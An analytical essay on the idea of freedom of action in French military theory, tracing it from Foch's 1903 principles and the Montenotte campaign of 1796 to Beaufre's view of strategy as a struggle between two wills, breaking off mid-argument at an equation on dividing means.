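# Freedom of action in French strategic theory: Foch, Beaufre and the idea of power as the ability to choose

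## Principles of war and the French search for them after 1870

Freedom of action, in French *liberté d'action*, is the ability to carry out one's own will despite the enemy. French strategists have built much of their theory around it since the end of the nineteenth century. Ferdinand Foch, an artillery officer who later commanded the Allied armies in 1918, taught it as a principle of war and published it in 1903. André Beaufre, a general who wrote in the nuclear age, described it in a 1963 book as what two opponents struggle over. Lucien Poirier, a general of Beaufre's generation, treated it as a freedom to decide. All three advised keeping the ability to do what you want and denying it to the other side.

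The idea grew out of a run of French defeats and a belief, widespread among nineteenth-century soldiers, that war has a few permanent principles an officer can learn.

### What soldiers mean by a principle of war

A principle of war is a general guide to the conduct of war. Its users consider it permanent but accept that its application changes with the weapons, the ground and the opponent. Unlike a principle of mechanics, it cannot be used to calculate results. *The Origins and Adaptations of the Principles of War* (Alger, 1975) gives a working definition of a principle as a fundamental truth, or a word or saying that stands for one, that anyone planning a successful operation has to consider.

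The modern idea of principles of war dates from Napoleon's time. Napoleon told one of his marshals that if he ever had the time, he would write a book explaining the principles of war so clearly that any soldier could follow them. Antoine-Henri Jomini, his most influential interpreter, wrote in 1837 that there were a small number of such principles and that it was dangerous for a commander to ignore them. The main one was to use most of one's forces together at the decisive point. Jomini never settled how many others there were. His books offer ten or twelve supporting maxims, which vary from book to book, and in 1849 he thought there might be only three or four principles in all.

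His readers disagreed about whether the principles of war could be listed in full. Patrick MacDougall, who taught at the British Staff College, printed a list of three in 1856: throw the mass of your army against fractions of the enemy's, strike at his communications without exposing your own, and always work on interior lines (from a central position, with shorter distances to cover than the enemy). Others, among them the American naval writer Alfred Thayer Mahan, accepted that there were principles but doubted that anyone could list them all. Their view prevailed until the First World War. Foch stood somewhere between the two camps. His list ended in "etc." after naming economy of forces, freedom of action, the free disposition of forces and security.

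The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart took that "etc." as a sign of a feeble theory. Martin Motte, in his introduction to *De la guerre* (2023), a new edition of Foch's two books, replies that Foch wanted to train officers' judgment, and that a closed list would have been useless for this. Motte adds that the length of a list is partly arbitrary, because one can split or merge principles. The French principle of concentration of efforts, for example, covers what the Americans list separately as objective, unity of command and mass. This is a fair defence, but if lists are this flexible, the presence of freedom of action on one of them is weak evidence that it matters.

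The British army was the first to adopt an official list of principles of war, in 1920. The list drew on the writings of J. F. C. Fuller, an officer who had published eight principles of strategy in a wartime article. The Americans followed in 1921 with nine principles, which their regulation described as immutable, but the army then changed the list and dropped it in 1928. The British regulations of 1935 avoided the word "principle". Both armies returned to lists after the Second World War.

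In France, by contrast, a board under Marshal Philippe Pétain considered the question in 1921 and refused to define principles of war, because it believed the search would only produce "vague formulae, far removed from reality." French regulations first included principles in 1936. The main lists that Alger reproduces compare as follows.

| Regulations | What they list | Where freedom of action appears |
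|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1920 | Maintenance of the objective, offensive action, surprise, concentration, economy of force, security, mobility, co-operation | In the explanation of security |
| United States, 1921 | Much the same eight, with simplicity added | Nowhere |
| France, 1936 | Impose your will on the enemy, maintain liberty of action, strict economy of forces; surprise and foresight also stressed | As a principle |
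| United States, 1949 | Objective, simplicity, unity of command, offensive, maneuver, mass, economy of forces, surprise, security | In the explanation of the offensive |
| France, 1973 | Concentration of efforts, freedom of action, economy of forces | As a principle |

British and American officers knew the idea of freedom of action, but only the French manuals gave it a heading of its own. The British and American manuals treated it as something a commander keeps by doing other things properly, such as protecting his force or attacking.

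Many serious people have thought it misguided to list principles of war. The German army never adopted a definitive list, and its 1923 regulations cited the elder Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff who had beaten France in 1870, for the view that in war one does what the concrete case demands. The American admiral J. C. Wylie called the lists "an unaware substitution of slogan for thought." A French journal article of 1922 argued that the German general von Kluck had lost in 1914 by applying the proper principles, and that Foch had won in 1918 by disregarding them. Alger leaves open whether the principles are sound, but shows that soldiers have not always known them in their present form. Frederick the Great, for example, opened his instructions to his generals with the problem of desertion, which is on none of the modern lists.

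### The working vocabulary

Three terms recur in French writing on the subject. Strategy, which Jomini described as making war on the map, is deciding where armies go and why. Tactics is handling troops in contact with the enemy. A decision is the event that settles a conflict, which for most nineteenth-century writers meant a won battle.

Economy of force means dividing one's forces so that as many as possible serve the main action and as few as possible serve everything else. The English phrase is misleading because the principle has little to do with thrift, and a general who holds back troops he could have used at the main point is breaking it. Shurkin (2020) recounts in *Modern War for Romantics* that Foch explained the principle with a proverb about not hunting two hares at once. Concentration, the other half of the same idea, means assembling superior strength at the decisive time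 and place, which a commander can usually do only by using fewer troops elsewhere. A smaller army can also beat a larger one this way, by using all its forces against one part of the enemy at a time.

The main body (*gros*) is the force a commander keeps for the decisive blow. The advance guard is made up of smaller forces that scout, cover the main body and hold the enemy in place. Security (*sûreté*) is Foch's term for the measures, such as scouting and covering troops, that keep the enemy from preventing one's action. He compared it to walking through a dark house with an arm stretched out in front. The advance guard, like the arm, has to reach the right distance. If it meets the enemy too close to the main body, the main body has to react at once, on the enemy's terms. If it is too far ahead, the army may not be able to come together in time.

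These demands conflict, as Foch said on the first pages of his book. An army has to spread out to march and send detachments away to scout and cover, yet it has to concentrate to fight. Much of generalship is deciding which need is most pressing at a given moment. The French war school was still teaching a version of this in the 1960s. Its notes on tactics treated concentration of effort and freedom of action as opposing principles and called the right balance between them economy of forces.

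### The defeat of 1870 and the new war school

In the summer of 1870 France went to war with Prussia and its German allies. Within weeks one French army was trapped in the fortress of Metz and another had surrendered at Sedan with Emperor Napoleon III. France lost Alsace and part of Lorraine in the peace of 1871. Foch, born in 1851, was in Metz to sit the entrance examination for the École polytechnique, the state engineering school, and saw some of the collapse from there. In his preface to Foch, General Benoît Durieux traces Foch's choice of a military career to that experience.

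French officers had several possible explanations for the defeat, including worse organisation and artillery. According to Alger, they concluded that attitudes and behaviour had failed more than equipment. French commanders had been passive, waiting while the Prussians acted. Alger thinks this is why the French came to prefer principles that concern the commander's mind, such as freedom of action, and took little interest in operational ones, such as making the enemy's army the objective of every campaign. Alger seems right about the preference, but the lack of interest in operational principles is hard to reconcile with Foch, who, as Shurkin points out, followed the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in making the destruction of the enemy's forces the object of battle.

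Foch (1920), in *The Principles of War*, the English version of his 1903 book, put a good deal of the blame on the classroom. France founded its new war school in 1876, but in his view it taught war on a rational and practical basis only from 1882–83. The older teaching, as he described it, began sensibly enough by treating the result of a war as a function of many variables:

$$f(a, b, c, \ldots, k, l, m)$$

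Here $a$, $b$, $c$ and so on stand for moral factors, such as the quality of the troops, the will of the commander and the passions that the war arouses. The last few letters stand for material ones: armament, supply, ground, numbers. Nobody could measure the moral factors, so the teachers assumed that they were equal on both sides and treated them as constants. That left

$$f(k, l, m)$$

and the conclusion that victory goes to the side with more men, better guns and stronger positions. Foch's objection was that the simplification had thrown away the most important part of the problem. Defeat, he thought, is a state of mind, a discouragement that the victor produces in the loser by moral and material means together. A theory that leaves out morale as a cause leaves it out as an effect too. He compared such a training to learning to ride on a jointed cardboard horse.

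A second school in the French army had reacted by holding that only war can teach war. Foch rejected this as well, arguing that nobody can start a war for the sake of its lessons, and that the opening battles, which he expected to be decisive, would be over before the army had absorbed them. His evidence was the war of 1866. The Austrians had fought as recently as 1859, yet they lost to the Prussians, who by his account had studied war but had not fought one since 1815. The example is weaker than he made it look, since Prussia had fought and beaten Denmark in 1864. Still, few would dispute that Prussian officers had studied war more systematically than their opponents.

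Only history remained, so the war school would take past campaigns apart, put the student in the commander's place, with his orders, fatigue and patchy information, and ask what he would do. The method was Prussian, and armies across the Western world were copying it. For Foch, the principles were what a student should find in past cases and apply to the next one.

### From Foch's lectures to supreme command

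Foch had no experience of combat when he began this work. He had served in artillery garrisons and on staffs, and had studied at the war school from 1885 to 1887. He returned there to teach general tactics from 1895 to 1901. He then turned the lectures into two books, *Des principes de la guerre* in 1903 and *De la conduite de la guerre* in 1904.

Freedom of action is now associated with Foch, but he did not invent the principle. Colonel Louis Maillard, who taught the same course before him, had already made it his first principle, with security as the main way of keeping it, and economy of force his second. Maillard published these views in 1891. Guillaume Bonnal, who succeeded Maillard and preceded Foch, also stressed economy of force. Durieux even argues that the principles are really Maillard's and that Foch deserves attention for his way of reasoning.

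Critics, including the historian Marc Bloch in 1940, have often complained that Foch's books offered Napoleon's battles as a model for an age of machine guns. Motte answered by counting pages. The first book gives 64 pages to Napoleon's wars and about 110 to the wars of German unification, and all 351 pages of the second are about the war of 1870. Foch was writing chiefly about the most recent war between great European powers that he could study, which France had lost. Motte does concede that Foch misjudged the infantry combat of his own day and left machine guns out of his analysis.

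Foch directed the war school from 1908 to 1911. In August 1914, as a corps commander, he attacked at Morhange against orders to hold. By the spring of 1918 he was supreme commander of the Allied armies, which won the war that November. His command and the victory gave his book an authority that his teaching alone could not have. Reviewing the English translation in March 1919, The Spectator (1919) called it "evident to all the world that the Marshal's doctrine was sound," and singled out surprise and concentration as the parts that events had justified.

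The war shows that Foch could learn, but it is much weaker evidence that his principles were true. In his 1918 preface, Foch wrote that a nation's industrial capacity now partly determines the power of its armies, which hardly vindicates the lectures he wrote in the 1890s. Shurkin describes how Foch changed his methods as the war went on, taking up the methodical use of heavy artillery and giving up the hunt for a single decisive battle. Foch's biographer Jean-Christophe Notin is harsher, and thinks that his teaching did more to bring about defeat than to prepare victory.

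### Beaufre and a second run of defeats

Foch saw one catastrophe as a student, whereas Beaufre, born in 1902, took part in several as an officer. Shurkin (2020) describes his career in *Grand Strategy Is Total*. Beaufre was on the headquarters staff in 1940, when Germany overran France in six weeks. He commanded units in the successful campaigns of 1943–45, then served on the staff of General Jean de Lattre de Tassigny in Indochina, where France was losing a colonial war to the Vietnamese communists. He led a division in Algeria, which became independent in 1962. In 1956 he commanded the French forces in the Suez expedition, when France, Britain and Israel attacked Egypt and then had to withdraw under American and Soviet pressure.

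Beaufre retired in 1961 and began to write. He said France had suffered "25 years of almost uninterrupted failures," and he refused to blame them on bad luck or lack of means. He held that the loser deserves his fate, because defeat always comes from errors of thought before or during the conflict. This harsh doctrine seems hard to test, since one can find an error of thought behind any defeat after the event, but it explains why a retired general would go back to first principles. *Introduction to Strategy* came out in French in 1963 and in English in 1965, and the half-dozen books on strategy that followed mostly elaborate it.

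Beaufre took a great deal from Foch, especially the idea of freedom of action. However, he wrote that Foch's principles are so abstract that they are valid everywhere but of no practical use.

The same complaint can be made about freedom of action. If it means the ability to carry out one's will, it may have no content until somebody says what is willed. Two generals with the same troops in the same place may be free in different respects if one wants to hold a town and the other wants to get his army away intact. It is also unclear whether one side's gain in freedom has to be the other's loss. The French advice to keep one's own freedom and take away the enemy's suggests that it does, but these could be two separate aims. The largest doubt is whether the ability to choose can serve as a general measure of strategic power, one that would let us rank generals or states without knowing their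 goals. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence face a similar problem, because they often define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

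## Foch: freedom to carry out a task despite the enemy

The officers Foch taught rarely had to ask what their freedom was for, because their orders set the aim. In the fourth chapter of *The Principles of War*, he introduces freedom of action as something a subordinate needs to carry out his orders while an enemy tries to stop him. He then extends it into a principle for the whole of war, which is the weaker part of the argument.

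### A corollary of economy of force

Foch calls freedom of action a corollary of the "theorem" of economy of force. To bring as many troops as possible into a common action, a commander first has to split them into a main body, which relies on striking power, and advance guards, which rely on what Foch calls resisting power, the ability of a small force to hold out temporarily against a larger one. The parts must then reunite in both time and space, a condition Foch borrows from Clausewitz.

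So no part of the army may decide for itself where to go, when to arrive or whether to seek a fight, even one it would win. Up to this point, Foch is arguing against freedom. He compares the commander-in-chief to a composer who also conducts the orchestra, and the other generals to musicians who play the parts he wrote.

In peacetime a staff can expect an order to produce the result it intended. In war, as Moltke warned in a passage that Foch quotes, the adversary has an independent will and makes his own dispositions. A general ordered to reach a crossroads by dawn may find Austrian troops already there. If he can neither push past them nor hold them off, he cannot obey, and the army starts the battle without his force. Each detached force must therefore keep its freedom of action, meaning the power to carry out its own task despite the enemy.

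Foch's derivation of freedom of action holds if, as he believed, armies win wars by massing for battle. A guerrilla band that never intends to mass its forces would not need freedom of action for this purpose, though it might well want it for other reasons.

### Freedom in order to obey

The chapter's title ends "Freedom of Action as a Function of Obedience" in Hilaire Belloc's English translation. The third French edition of *Des principes de la guerre* (Foch, 1911) has the plainer *liberté d'action pour obéir*, freedom of action in order to obey, which makes freedom a means to obedience. The chapter's epigraph is a reprimand from Napoleon to an officer who had been ordered to march on a place called Cairo and had not gone. Napoleon told him that a soldier's talent lies in overcoming the difficulties of an operation, and that difficulties are no reason for letting it fail.

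Foch argues that anyone who commands a detachment needs more than the passive obedience wanted by the armies of the old monarchies, in which a man does what he is told and keeps his thoughts to himself. He allows that such obedience may be enough for a private soldier, though he thinks even a private performs better when he understands what he is doing. As armies grow and spread out, the supreme commander can still decide what result he wants, but he can no longer prescribe how each part should reach it, so his subordinates have to work that out for themselves.

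Foch calls this active obedience. The subordinate must understand what his superior is trying to achieve and adopt that purpose as his own, even if he would have chosen another. He must then combine the means he has in whatever way suits the circumstances, of which he is the only judge. Foch does not consider an officer disciplined merely because he breaks no rules, or because he carries out an order as far as it seems reasonable to him, as Foch accuses General de Failly of doing in August 1870. Doing nothing in order to avoid blame is also indiscipline. Foch counts laziness of mind as an offence of the same kind as insubordination, and he does not accept ignorance as an excuse, since anyone who looks for knowledge can find it.

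The subordinate thus has wide freedom to choose the means but none to choose the end. This position is coherent but demanding, because orders seldom separate the two clearly. For example, an officer may honestly believe that guarding a town on his route is part of what his superior wants.

### From the order to the whole of war

After tying freedom to obedience, Foch considers it apart from obedience. He writes that, like economy of force, it will become "fundamental to all acts of war", for two reasons. First, an army needs freedom in every operation, to get to a place, stay there and go on to the next. Second, freedom is what distinguishes the victor from the vanquished at the end of a war. The victor is free to do what he wills to the other side and to exact what he wills from it, while the loser has to grant whatever the victor prescribes. Foch concludes that an army that wants to be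 free at the end must protect its freedom from the beginning.

This argument treats two kinds of freedom as one. The freedom of a marching column is a condition of winning, whereas the freedom of a victor is a result of it. One does not guarantee or require the other. A general can protect every march and still lose the battle that follows, or tie his army down for months around a fortress and win the war by taking it. The argument is also open to the charge of circularity, because if victory means being free at the end, victors are free by definition.

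The practical advice Foch draws from it is sounder. A commander should never plan an action without planning how to stop the enemy from spoiling it. Foch compares war to fencing, where a fencer stays guarded while attacking and keeps threatening the opponent while parrying. Beaufre later made this contest between two wills the centre of strategy.

Foch supports the wide version of the principle with a maxim: "The art of war is the art of keeping one's own freedom of action." He credits it to Xenophon, the Athenian soldier and historian of the fourth century BC. The maxim appears twice in the chapter, and neither time does Foch name a work. The French has *liberté d'action* the first time and simply *liberté* the second, a difference lost in Belloc's English. Elsewhere in the book, Foch says that Xenophon used the *Cyropaedia*, his life of the Persian king Cyrus, to present his own ideas about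 war, so that would be an obvious place to look. A web search for the maxim found no text of Xenophon that contains it, but this falls well short of a check of his works, and the line could be a loose paraphrase or something Foch had read at second hand. Until somebody finds the passage, it seems safest to treat the sentence as Foch's.

### Security and the free disposal of forces

Because officers cannot order freedom of action directly, Foch treats security as its practical form, which they can provide by ordering outposts, flank guards and patrols. He divides security into two parts.

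Material security protects troops from attack when they cannot or do not want to strike back. It lets them sleep, eat and march when danger is near. Tactical security lets a force carry on with its orders whatever the enemy does. An army can have one without the other. Its men may be safe behind their outposts while the enemy blocks the road they need. Foch gives the example of a French corps that lost both kinds of security at Beaumont on 30 August 1870. It had no outposts, so the Germans fired into its camp. It also had no covering force further out, so it had to fight on the road it was supposed to use to reach and cross the Meuse.

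In a footnote he puts the matter as a formula:

$$S = f(T, D, P)$$

Here $S$ is the security of the main body, $T$ is the time the cover must last, $D$ is the distance at which it must keep the enemy, and $P$ is the resisting power of the covering force. The situation fixes $T$ and $D$, so the officer commanding the cover can change only $P$. An army corps thirteen or fourteen miles long, for instance, takes five or six hours to pass a given point. He can raise $P$ by occupying strong points and opening fire at long range, or by fighting as he falls back, so that the enemy takes longer to gain ground. A weak covering force has to stand further out than a strong one because it needs more room to retreat.

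Foch never defines the function $f$, so nobody could calculate $S$ from it. The formula is also a little odd coming a few chapters after he mocked older teachers for writing war as a function of material quantities, and it has no variable for morale either. Still, the trade-off between numbers and distance is practical advice, and an officer could easily get it wrong.

An army that has reached the battlefield safely is not yet ready to fight. A corps arrives in a long column and has to close up, find out where to attack and spread out facing that point. For several hours its commander can use only part of it, and if he sends the troops in as they arrive, he wastes them "drop by drop", as Foch puts it. The free disposal of forces is the commander's ability to use them where, when and how he wants once they have arrived. The advance guard provides it, and part of its work is to attack the enemy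 so that he cannot move away, which Foch compares to taking a man by the collar before hitting him. A carefully prepared blow is useless against an enemy who can leave, so Foch is plainly concerned here with taking away the enemy's freedom as well as keeping the commander's.

His most striking example is the Prussian General von Kettler, who stood outside Dijon in January 1871 with five weak battalions. He faced an army that Foch puts at 50,000 men, led by Giuseppe Garibaldi, the Italian revolutionary, who was fighting for France. Kettler attacked on 21 January and failed. Two days later he heard from peasants and prisoners that many French troops were leaving, and he attacked again to hold them there. This attack also failed. Kettler lost 16 officers and 362 men, and the French captured a flag. But Garibaldi concluded that he faced a large German force and stayed on the defensive in Dijon,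 congratulating himself on his successes. Meanwhile another German army disastrously defeated the French army that Garibaldi had orders to join.

It is hard to say whether Kettler took away Garibaldi's freedom of action. Foch insists that nothing material prevented Garibaldi from leaving one division in Dijon and marching off with the rest. In one sense, then, Garibaldi kept his freedom throughout and failed to use it, though in another he lost it, because he no longer believed that he could go. Foch does not distinguish between the options a commander has and those he thinks he has, and he prefers to treat the case as disobedience. But the case suggests that a small force can greatly restrict an enemy's freedom by making him believe he has less of it than he does.

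Dupas, in *Foch*, an undated paper for the French defence ministry, finds two meanings of freedom of action in Foch's work. In the chapter on obedience, Dupas takes it to mean a subordinate's initiative in choosing how to carry out a superior's idea. Where Foch discusses the free disposal of forces, Dupas takes it to mean staying out of reach of the enemy's will. The French army now teaches this second meaning as freedom of action, so on Dupas's reading the modern rule comes from Foch's principle of free disposal rather than from the principle Foch called freedom of action.

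Dupas is right about the two meanings, but he sorts them too neatly by chapter. In the chapter on obedience, Foch also tells a commander to escape the enemy's will and to parry anything that might keep his action from succeeding. The same chapter has a third meaning that Dupas does not count, the victor's freedom to dictate terms. The differences matter because different people limit each freedom. A superior limits a subordinate's initiative through his orders, and the enemy limits a force's ability to carry them out. After a complete victory, nobody on the losing side can limit the victor.

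### Bonaparte in the mountains, April 1796

Foch's main evidence that these ideas work is the opening of Bonaparte's first campaign in Italy, which he follows almost hour by hour. In March 1796 the French army lay along the coast west of Genoa, short of food, money and boots. Two allied armies faced it from inland, the Austrians under Beaulieu and the Piedmontese under Colli. The allies distrusted each other and had different things to defend. Bonaparte planned to cross the mountains by a low pass behind Savona and seize Carcare, where the roads to Piedmont and to Austrian-held Lombardy met. That would put him between the two armies and let him beat the Piedmontese first. Lazare Carnot, who had reorganised the armies of the Revolution, wanted the main blow to fall on the stronger Austrians. Foch sides with Bonaparte, because a French army that marched on into Lombardy would have left an unbeaten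 enemy beside its only line of supply.

Three advance guards covered the French: one at Voltri, on the coast towards Genoa; one at Montenegino, in the hills above Savona; and one at Ormea, towards Piedmont. Foch claims that they enabled the army to act in any of three directions before its commander had to choose one.

Beaulieu moved first, sending about 7,400 Austrians in two columns against Voltri on 10 April. Cervoni, who commanded there, resisted until evening, lit many fires and withdrew at ten o'clock, having lost 100 or 200 men. Beaulieu marched in at midnight and did nothing the next morning. On 11 April another Austrian general, d'Argenteau, came over the hills with about 4,000 men and reached the earthworks at Montenegino, where Rampon held him off all afternoon with about 1,500.

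From these two fights Bonaparte learned how scattered the Austrians were and how few stood above Savona. That night he ordered his troops to come together. According to Foch, he expected to have the following forces within reach on the morning of 12 April, all less than five miles from one another.

| Commander | Men | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Rampon and Laharpe | 9,300 | Attack d'Argenteau in front and flank |
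| Massena | 3,500 | Come round behind him |
| Augereau | 6,000 | March by Carcare on Cairo, between the two enemy armies |
| Dommartin | 3,000 | Wait for orders at Montefreddo |
| Joubert | 2,000 | Wait for orders at Altare |
| Total | 23,800 | |

Further west, Serurier used few troops to keep the Piedmontese occupied. The attack at daybreak broke d'Argenteau's force, and d'Argenteau could collect only 700 men during the rest of the day. Bonaparte then turned towards Cairo.

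The next day went less well. Augereau was late, partly because his division had been waiting for equipment, and 1,000 of his 6,000 men had no musket. The delay gave an enemy general, Provera, time to gather 2,000 men and shut himself up in the old castle of Cosseria, where he held out until the following morning. Massena had orders to take the village of Dego, where the French expected to find only fugitives. He arrived with about 2,000 men and found a garrison in strong positions.

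Massena's next move is a good example of active obedience. He stuck to his job as an advance guard, rather than marching towards the guns he could hear at Cosseria or taking up a defensive position to block the road. He sent skirmishers along a wide front, opened fire with the few guns he had and made the defenders reveal where they were, while holding enough men back to avoid a serious fight. Nobody had ordered a reconnaissance, but it served the purpose of the order he had. Bonaparte refused to divide his reserve between Dego and Cosseria because that would have made him weak at both.

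When Cosseria surrendered on the morning of 14 April, Bonaparte turned the main body on Dego. The force available there had grown from about 2,000 men to 18,000 in a day. Skirmishers and artillery kept the defenders busy in front while other columns worked round both sides and cut the roads out of the village. This preparation took most of the day, and nearly everyone attacked at once between three and four in the afternoon. Foch understood freedom of action as this use of small forces to hold or delay the enemy in several places so that the large one can go where its commander wants.

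The case has weaknesses, most of which appear in Foch's own narrative. After the victory, Massena's hungry men scattered to loot the villages. An Austrian detachment surprised them and drove them out of Dego, and Bonaparte had to come back on 15 April and storm it again. He lost two days. Shortages of food, boots and muskets seem to have restricted him at least as much as the Austrians did, and a principle of doing one's will *despite the enemy* does little to address those shortages.

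Beaulieu also helped Bonaparte a good deal by sending out his columns where they could not support each other and leaving Colli uninformed. Foch anticipates this objection, arguing that even if Beaulieu had brought 12,000 or 15,000 men to Montenotte, Bonaparte would have had 24,000 to meet them. But that figure includes Augereau's and Dommartin's troops, and Foch himself reports that Augereau arrived only during the day and Dommartin in the evening. Without them the French had 14,800 men in the morning, which would have made it an even fight. The campaign shows how a divided army can reunite against a slow opponent, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when the opponent is just as quick.

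### The offensives of 1914

In August 1914 the French army attacked along its frontiers and suffered terrible losses, for which Liddell Hart blamed Foch's teaching. Foch had offered his lectures to young officers as shepherds' fires, lit on a stormy coast to guide the uncertain sailor. Liddell Hart, whom Dupas quotes in French, used the same image to say that Foch's doctrine had led France's military navigators among reefs where they nearly perished. A younger generation had taken Foch's praise of the will to conquer to mean that it could solve every problem, and came to believe that an army had only to attack to win.

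Much of what Foch wrote supports this. In the 1905 preface to the second edition, he concluded from the Russo-Japanese War that a manoeuvring offensive finally overcomes every resistance, and that passive defence ends in disaster however devoted the defenders are. Dupas quotes him as saying in 1897 that the fire an attacker suffers is a secondary consideration. As late as 1911, Foch wrote that an army must keep attacking the enemy's front, "however formidable" it may be, so that the defenders cannot leave it to reinforce a threatened wing.

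Foch's defenders point out that he also taught security, the subject of about half of *The Principles of War*. Colonel de Grandmaison's circle rejected that teaching and was behind the pre-war regulations, which required attackers to press every assault home with the bayonet and to accept bloody sacrifices. Dupas stresses that Foch took no part in drawing up the war plans. Liddell Hart himself conceded that by 1914 Foch's teaching looked old-fashioned, and that officers took his concern with security for a lack of faith in the French soldier. In the 1911 preface, Foch described how armies in South Africa and Manchuria had groped for each other like blind men. He then asked who would now advise advancing in a mass with no advance guard, and argued that security mattered more than ever.

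This is a good reply, but it does not clear Foch, who had taught Grandmaison. Dupas, who is generally sympathetic to Foch, concludes that he bears an indirect but far from negligible share of the blame, because he set out to cure officers of the passivity of 1870 and did not consider how far they might go in the opposite direction. Foch's biographer Louis Madelin thought Foch would probably not have advised the general offensive of August 1914. That is a guess, and it fits badly with Foch's own attack at Morhange that month, which was part of an offensive that failed, as Theatrum Belli's *Ferdinand Foch marechal de France* recounts.

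Foch came to agree with some of the criticism. In his memoirs, according to Dupas, he wrote that the army of 1914 had carried the spirit of the offensive so far that it excluded everything else, and that this had often led to blind and brutal tactics. He did not give up the offensive itself, but he regretted how badly the army had handled it. He also admitted after the war that attackers had needed more than ten times as many guns, as well as armoured vehicles to hunt down the machine guns. He had begun to change his mind by November 1915, when he called in a report for an end to brutal mass assaults and proposed a series of prepared attacks characterised by "destruction and repetition".

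Philpott (2026), in *Ferdinand Foch and the Operational Level of War, Part 1*, makes a stronger claim for Foch. Philpott argues that Foch reexamined his failures of 1914 and 1915 in light of his pre-war thought and worked out a "scientific" method of battle, which matched what armies attempted to the men and material they had. He credits the method with making attacks effective again by the later part of the Battle of the Somme in 1916. If he is right, the old theory did not prevent Foch from learning and may have helped him. But Foch knew the whole theory and had two years of war in which to correct it, whereas Liddell Hart's charge concerns the officers who had only the lectures, or what the army had made of them by August 1914.

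On that narrower charge, Liddell Hart seems about half right. Foch told his students not to rush at the enemy like wild boars and to fit their aims to their means. Had the army taken his chapters on security seriously, it would have attacked more carefully. But he also taught that only battle decides anything and that defeat is a state of mind, and officers who believed this had a ready reason to skip those chapters. Foch never thought that the war had changed the principles. In his September 1918 foreword to the English translation, he conceded that machine guns and barbed wire had for a time made the offensive powerless and that war had become an entirely new art. But he wrote that the fundamental truths remained, just as the laws of mechanics apply to a building whether the architect uses wood, stone or reinforced concrete. An engineer, however, can use those laws to work out beforehand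 whether a beam will hold, and the army had no such warning from Foch's principles in August 1914.

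## Beaufre: strategy as a struggle between two wills for freedom of action

Foch believed his principles had survived the First World War, but many French officers concluded that strategy itself had failed. In *The Transformation of Strategy* (1966), Beaufre describes how French planners came to treat war as an engineering problem instead, calculating how many automatic weapons a defence needed per kilometre of front and how many tons of shells an attack needed per square kilometre. They planned to hold an unbroken line with about a hundred divisions, backed by the Maginot fortifications, and to attack no earlier than the second year of the war. The plan collapsed within weeks in 1940. Beaufre thought French equipment had been less deficient than people said. In his view, the French had lost the tradition of strategy, and someone had to rebuild it from the beginning.

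Beaufre started with what two opponents do to each other in any conflict. He defined strategy as a dialectic of wills and concluded that this contest comes down to a struggle for freedom of action. A reader can accept the definition without accepting the conclusion, which depends on several further steps, though the two are easy to confuse.

### The definition

The French wording, in the 1998 edition of Beaufre's *Introduction à la stratégie*, is "l'art de la dialectique des volontés employant la force pour résoudre leur conflit", or the art of the dialectic of wills that use force to settle their conflict. "Dialectic" here means that each side acts in response to the other, so neither can plan as if it were alone. The definition does not mention freedom of action. It also does not limit the number of wills, although the 1965 English translation has "two opposing wills". According to Shurkin,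 Beaufre corrected the English editions of his books, so he presumably accepted the change. His argument also assumes two sides.

Military Strategy Magazine quotes another of Beaufre's definitions, in which strategy is the art of applying force so that it contributes as much as possible to the ends that policy sets. This describes a single actor with an aim and some means. The dialectic adds an opponent who is trying to make that actor fail, and the argument about freedom of action depends on that opponent.

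### From two wills to freedom of action

Beaufre gets from the definition to his conclusion in a single paragraph, which Shurkin translates. The steps are these:

1. A conflict ends with a decision, and the decision is psychological. One side becomes convinced that starting a fight, or continuing one, is useless.
2. To bring this about, each side chooses a decisive point to strike. The choice depends on where the opponent is vulnerable.
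3. Each side also chooses a preparatory manoeuvre that will let it reach that point, by frightening, paralysing or surprising the opponent.
4. Both sides do this at once, so the two manoeuvres collide.
5. The side that stops the other's manoeuvre and completes its own succeeds.
6. The contest of wills is therefore a struggle for freedom of action, in which each side tries to keep its own and deny it to the other.

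The idea that the decision is psychological comes from Foch, who taught that defeat is a state of mind. Foch expected victory in battle to produce that state, whereas Beaufre accepts any situation that demoralises the enemy enough to make him give in. The New York Review of Books took this as a reversal of Clausewitz, who wanted to break the enemy's morale by winning on the battlefield. Beaufre ended his 1966 essay with the words "We are thus very far from Clausewitz", so he seems to have agreed.

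That was an exaggeration. In *Clausewitz and Beaufre*, a student essay from King's College London, Abegglen argues that every part of Beaufre's theory is already in *On War*. Clausewitz wrote that an engagement can decide matters even if one side only offers it and nobody fights. He also thought that breaking up the enemy's alliance could be a much shorter route to the goal than destroying the enemy's armies. Abegglen is persuasive about the parts, but he grants that Clausewitz never explained how a government should combine political and military action in one plan, which Beaufre at least tried to do.

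The fifth step of the derivation does not cover every outcome, because both sides may complete their manoeuvres, or neither may. In the late summer of 1914, the French offensive in Lorraine and the German march through Belgium both failed, and the war went on for four more years. Beaufre could answer that the struggle had not finished and that the rule identifies the eventual winner. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the rule less useful to anyone planning the war.

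The last step is more doubtful. "Freedom of action" normally suggests having several options, but the argument shows at most that a side must keep the enemy from blocking the plan it has chosen. Suppose a general has committed every soldier to one attack that the enemy cannot stop. He has no other option left, yet he has all the freedom that the fifth step requires. Keeping several plans open may well be a good way to avoid being blocked, since an enemy who cannot tell which plan to block has to guard against all of them. But that is a separate argument, which the derivation does not include.

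Elsewhere, Beaufre uses freedom of action in the wider sense. Looking back on the 1930s, he complained that the French army could only mobilise the whole nation or do nothing. He wanted a small, fast force that would have given the government an option between these extremes, which Shurkin describes as a measure of liberty of action. Freedom here means the number and variety of options, and a government could have many options and still be unable to do the one thing it most wants.

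The phrase "struggle for freedom of action" seems to be Beaufre's, though people sometimes credit it to Foch. In the paragraph that Shurkin translates, Beaufre credits Foch only with "conserving liberty of action" and then draws the conclusion about a struggle himself. This matches Foch's chapter, where the maxim is about keeping one's own freedom. Foch knew that a commander could also take freedom from the enemy, as his praise for Kettler at Dijon shows, but he did not make this two-sided contest into a formula. Beaufre's phrase may be a little older than his 1963 book. *French Strategy Emergent* (1967), a critique of Beaufre in *World Politics*, lists a 1962 article of his called *Vue d'ensemble de la stratégie*, and the book's first chapter is also a general view of strategy.

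### Three uses for the same means

Beaufre's practical advice is about dividing one's means, which he treats as economy of force in a wider form. A strategist has three things to provide for: protection against the opponent's preparatory manoeuvre, his own preparatory manoeuvre, and the decisive action. If $p$, $m$ and $d$ are the shares of his means that go to each, then

$$p + m + d = 1$$

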